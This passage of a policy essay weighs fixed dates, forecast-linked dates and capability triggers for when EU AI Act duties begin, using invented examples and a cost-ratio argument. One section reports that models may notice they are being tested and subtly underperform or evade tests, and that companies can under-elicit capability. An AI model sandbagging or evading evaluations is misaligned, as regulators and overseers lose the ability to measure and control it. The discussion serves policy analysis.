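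These mechanisms affect which models and uses the duties cover, but they do not let the Commission change the dates in Article 113. This works well for the systemic risk rules because those duties already apply. If the scientific panel raises an alert about a model and the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk, its provider has the heavier duties without waiting for any date. However, the Commission does not have to act on an alert.

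It works less well for high-risk systems. Suppose that AI agents start to assess which employees a company should retrain, and the Commission thinks the law does not clearly cover this. It could add the use to Annex III in 2027, because employment is one of the annex's eight areas and the risk may be as great as in hiring. But the provider would still have no high-risk duties until 2 December 2027. The Commission probably could not add a coding agent that works on ordinary company software, since software development is not one of the eight areas. Legislators would have to add a new area, and the first review that must consider new areas is due on 2 August 2028, the day the last high-risk rules start.

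The full review of the Act is due a year later. If the Commission then proposed changes and legislators passed them in about eight months, as they did with the Omnibus, the changes would become law in spring 2030. People with short timelines expect AI to have taken over much of the work of AI researchers by then.

### Three ways to time a duty

An invented duty shows how the alternatives would work. Suppose that in January 2026 legislators decide that companies selling office agents must pay an outside laboratory to confirm that customers can always stop them. They want this in place before an agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a 40-hour week. They could time the duty in three ways:

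- **Fixed date.** The duty starts on 1 January 2029.
- **Forecast date.** Every January the Commission asks a panel when it sees a 50% chance of the milestone, and the duty starts one year before that. In 2026 the panel answers 1 January 2030.
- **Capability trigger.** The duty starts six months after the AI Office confirms that an agent on the market has reached the milestone. The Office needs three months to confirm this.

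At first the forecast gives the same start as the fixed date, so it makes a difference only if the panel changes its forecast. Suppose agents improve quickly and reach the milestone on 1 July 2027. When the Commission asks in January 2027, the panel has noticed some of the progress and moves its median to 1 January 2029. Now suppose progress is slow and agents reach the milestone on 1 July 2032. In January 2028, the panel moves its median to 1 January 2032 and leaves it there.

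| Design | Start if the milestone arrives on 1 July 2027 | Start if it arrives on 1 July 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 1 January 2029, 18 months late | 1 January 2029, 42 months early |
| Forecast date | 1 January 2028, 6 months late | 1 January 2031, 18 months early |
| Capability trigger | 1 April 2028, 9 months late | 1 April 2033, 9 months late |

With the fixed date, customers go without protection for 18 months if progress is fast, and companies pay for three and a half years of unnecessary tests if it is slow. The forecast date is better in both cases, but only because the invented panel revised its forecast in the right direction. If the panel had not noticed the fast progress in time, the duty would have started 18 months late, as with the fixed date. This could easily happen, because real panels have recently underestimated how fast AI agents would improve.

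The capability trigger does not require anyone to predict when an agent will reach the milestone, and companies never pay for tests before one has. But the duty always takes effect late, because the Office needs time to confirm that the milestone has been reached and companies need time to prepare.

Legislators could reduce the delay by setting the trigger at a lower capability. Google DeepMind does something similar in its safety policy, which now has "tracked" levels at which the company begins assessing and reducing a risk before a model reaches a "critical" level (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk).

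If the trigger for office agents were an eight-hour task instead of a 40-hour one, the AI Office would start the process earlier. Agents would then have to improve fivefold, or about 2.3 doublings, between the warning and the milestone. Greenblatt's estimates for the length of task that AI can complete half the time show how much notice this would give:

1. At the historical rate, one doubling every 210 days, agents take about 488 days to get from eight hours to 40.
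2. Confirmation and preparation take nine months, or about 274 days. The duty therefore starts around 214 days before the milestone.
3. At the 2025 rate, one doubling every 135 days, agents take only about 313 days. The duty starts 39 days before the milestone.

If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubled faster than about every 118 days, the duty would again apply too late. An early warning therefore gives the least notice when progress is fastest. Legislators could avoid this by setting the warning level very low, but that would bring back many of the drawbacks of starting too early.

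Legislators could also avoid choosing a start date for the milestone by starting the duty early, say on 1 January 2027, and applying it only to agents that can do the 40-hour tasks. A company would have no extra costs until it built such an agent, whether in 2027 or 2032. The company would then need the outside test before selling the agent.

The Act already ties duties to capability for models with systemic risk. Under the provision quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable tools, including benchmarks. The duties have applied since August 2025, and each new model comes under them when it becomes capable enough. A wrong forecast therefore doesn't matter much if someone measures capability correctly and companies already know how to comply.

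### Legal certainty and disagreement among forecasters

Governments rejected the readiness trigger in 2026 largely because companies would not have known when their duties started. Governments would probably have liked a capability trigger even less, because a company can follow the progress of standards through drafts and public meetings but cannot see what a competitor is training. Under the trigger in the example, a small company with a simple office agent might suddenly have six months to find a laboratory because a much larger company had released a better agent.

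A company can plan more easily for a rule that depends on its own product. OpenAI, for example, knows more about its next model than anyone else does, and it can test the model before deciding when to sell it.

A fixed date also provides limited certainty, as the last-minute change to the hiring rules showed. Companies might have found it easier to prepare for a published formula for moving the date than for months of negotiations, because they could have watched the forecast and estimated the new date themselves.

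EU legislators would probably need to specify the panel, milestone and calculation for such a formula in the law itself, rather than let the Commission choose the forecast it preferred. The EU treaties let them delegate power to the Commission only over the non-essential parts of a law, and the date on which duties begin could count as essential.

The choice of panel would then largely decide the date, because forecasters disagree so much about advanced AI. A government that wanted a late date could ask for a panel that would give it one.

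Even a single panel can give very different dates. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, two ways of asking about the same milestone produced answers 17 years apart, so the start date of a duty tied to the median would have shifted by as much. A company could reasonably object in court that the timing of its duties depended on the wording of a survey question.

### How early should a duty start?

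The median is also the wrong year to use if starting the duty late is worse than starting it early. Suppose each month the duty applies before the milestone costs companies €1 million, and each month without it after the milestone causes €9 million of harm. Delaying the duty another month then makes sense only while the chance that the milestone has already arrived is below 10%. At 10%, the expected saving (90% of €1 million) equals the expected harm (10% of €9 million).

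The duty should start when the probability that the capability has arrived reaches the harm of starting too early divided by the sum of the harms of starting too early and too late. The median forecast year is the right date only if the two harms are equal. The choice of probability matters a lot when forecasts are as spread out as those for AI. In the 2023 survey, the forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

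Under the same calculation, people can disagree about delaying a duty because they use different forecasts or because they weigh late protection against early compliance differently. Of the forecasts compared earlier, the long one put the chance of AGI by December 2027 at about 2%, and the short one put the chance of an Automated Coder by then at 23%. If a duty became necessary only at the forecast's milestone, and the harm from late protection were nine times the burden of early compliance, the duty could wait until December 2027 on the long forecast but not on the short one. Somebody who thought the harm and the burden were equal could accept the delay on both.

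The amounts are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate. The calculation applies only to duties that address something AI cannot yet do, so it does not cover most of the high-risk rules.

It also leaves out whether a mistake can be corrected. Legislators can postpone a duty that starts too early, as they did in 2026, but if a duty starts after someone has used AI to damage a power grid, they cannot undo the damage.

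### Who would measure the capability?

A capability trigger would give companies a reason to make their models look weaker. They could do this without falsifying a test, by asking a model to do a task without the tools it needs or by giving up on improving the result after a few attempts. The code of practice tries to prevent this by requiring a safety margin that accounts for "under-elicitation", a failure to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI makes a similar allowance in its framework by treating the result of a single round of capability testing as the least its model can do.

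Models can also distort test results without help from their makers. OpenAI's examples for its lowest loss of control tier include a model that, if prompted, realises someone is testing it and may subtly underperform when told to. A model at the next tier can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of test. The more dangerous a model is in this way, the less a regulator can rely on the test meant to start the duty.

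Most experience with such triggers comes from companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that have published policies for severe risks from their models. All the policies METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, at which a company promises to add protections or stop.

So far, these policies are a weak basis for a law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that outsiders could not easily predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted all of its competitors' best practices would score 54%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that some companies' policies still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules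 on who decides. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

The code requires measurable tiers, but *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises it for giving companies too little guidance on how to implement such requirements. Two companies could both follow the code and place similar models in different tiers. For a legal trigger, the AI Office would need a common test and more staff to run it.

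Tying the dates to forecasts would change companies' incentives. The executives whom von der Leyen relied on had reason to promise investors rapid progress. If a company's forecast could bring its duties forward, it would have a reason to predict slower progress to regulators than to investors. A large company might still exaggerate if early duties would hurt smaller competitors more. The AI Office could discourage both distortions by comparing each company's estimates under the code with what happened later. Companies must keep their frameworks up to date, so within a few years the Office should have a useful record of which companies forecast well.

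### The time that standards need

Tying the dates to a forecast or a trigger would not have produced the missing standards, which have taken the standards bodies more than three years. If work on a standard began only after a test had shown that AI was dangerous, six months would be far too little time to prepare it. Companies would ask for another postponement, using the same arguments as in 2025.

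interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains that European standards can take years, which was too long for the rules on general-purpose models, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice instead. They finished in about nine months, before the duties started. Legislators who wanted a capability trigger would probably need a similar code, written in advance and updated often.

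Forecasts might be most useful at this earlier stage. A forecast that office agents have a 20% chance of reaching some milestone by 2029 is too uncertain to justify fining a company, but it could justify starting to write a test and train people to use it. If the agents didn't reach the milestone by then, the EU would have paid for some unnecessary preparation, but no company would have broken the law.

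### Proposals for capability-based rules

The closest proposal from people involved in the AI Act came with the code of practice in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on its safety and security chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). In a statement, they and their vice-chairs asked the Commission to update the computing threshold and explore other kinds of threshold, including ones based on capability.

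The proposal was for a better way to decide which models have the heaviest duties, and it would not have changed the application dates. It was written on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would be in this group, but hundreds of models were expected to pass the existing threshold within a few years. A capability threshold could keep the group small without missing a dangerous model that needed little computing power.

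They also wanted the code reviewed at regular intervals, such as every two years, with immediate changes only in very rare emergencies. This is a compromise between certainty and speed, but two years is still long given the pace of recent AI progress.

Their most relevant suggestion was a foresight unit in the AI Office. They praised the Office's staff but thought the staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". Such a unit could tell the standards bodies what to work on next and check the companies' private estimates.

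Some AI companies also favour linking rules to capability. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic's policy includes advice to governments on how to regulate AI at different capability levels. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so governments would want other advice too.

Bengio, Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament have also signed an open letter with a simpler request, according to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia. It asks the Commission to make full use of the powers it already has over models with systemic risk. The Commission can use those powers now, without a new trigger, on any model in that class, including one that becomes dangerous years before a panel expected it.
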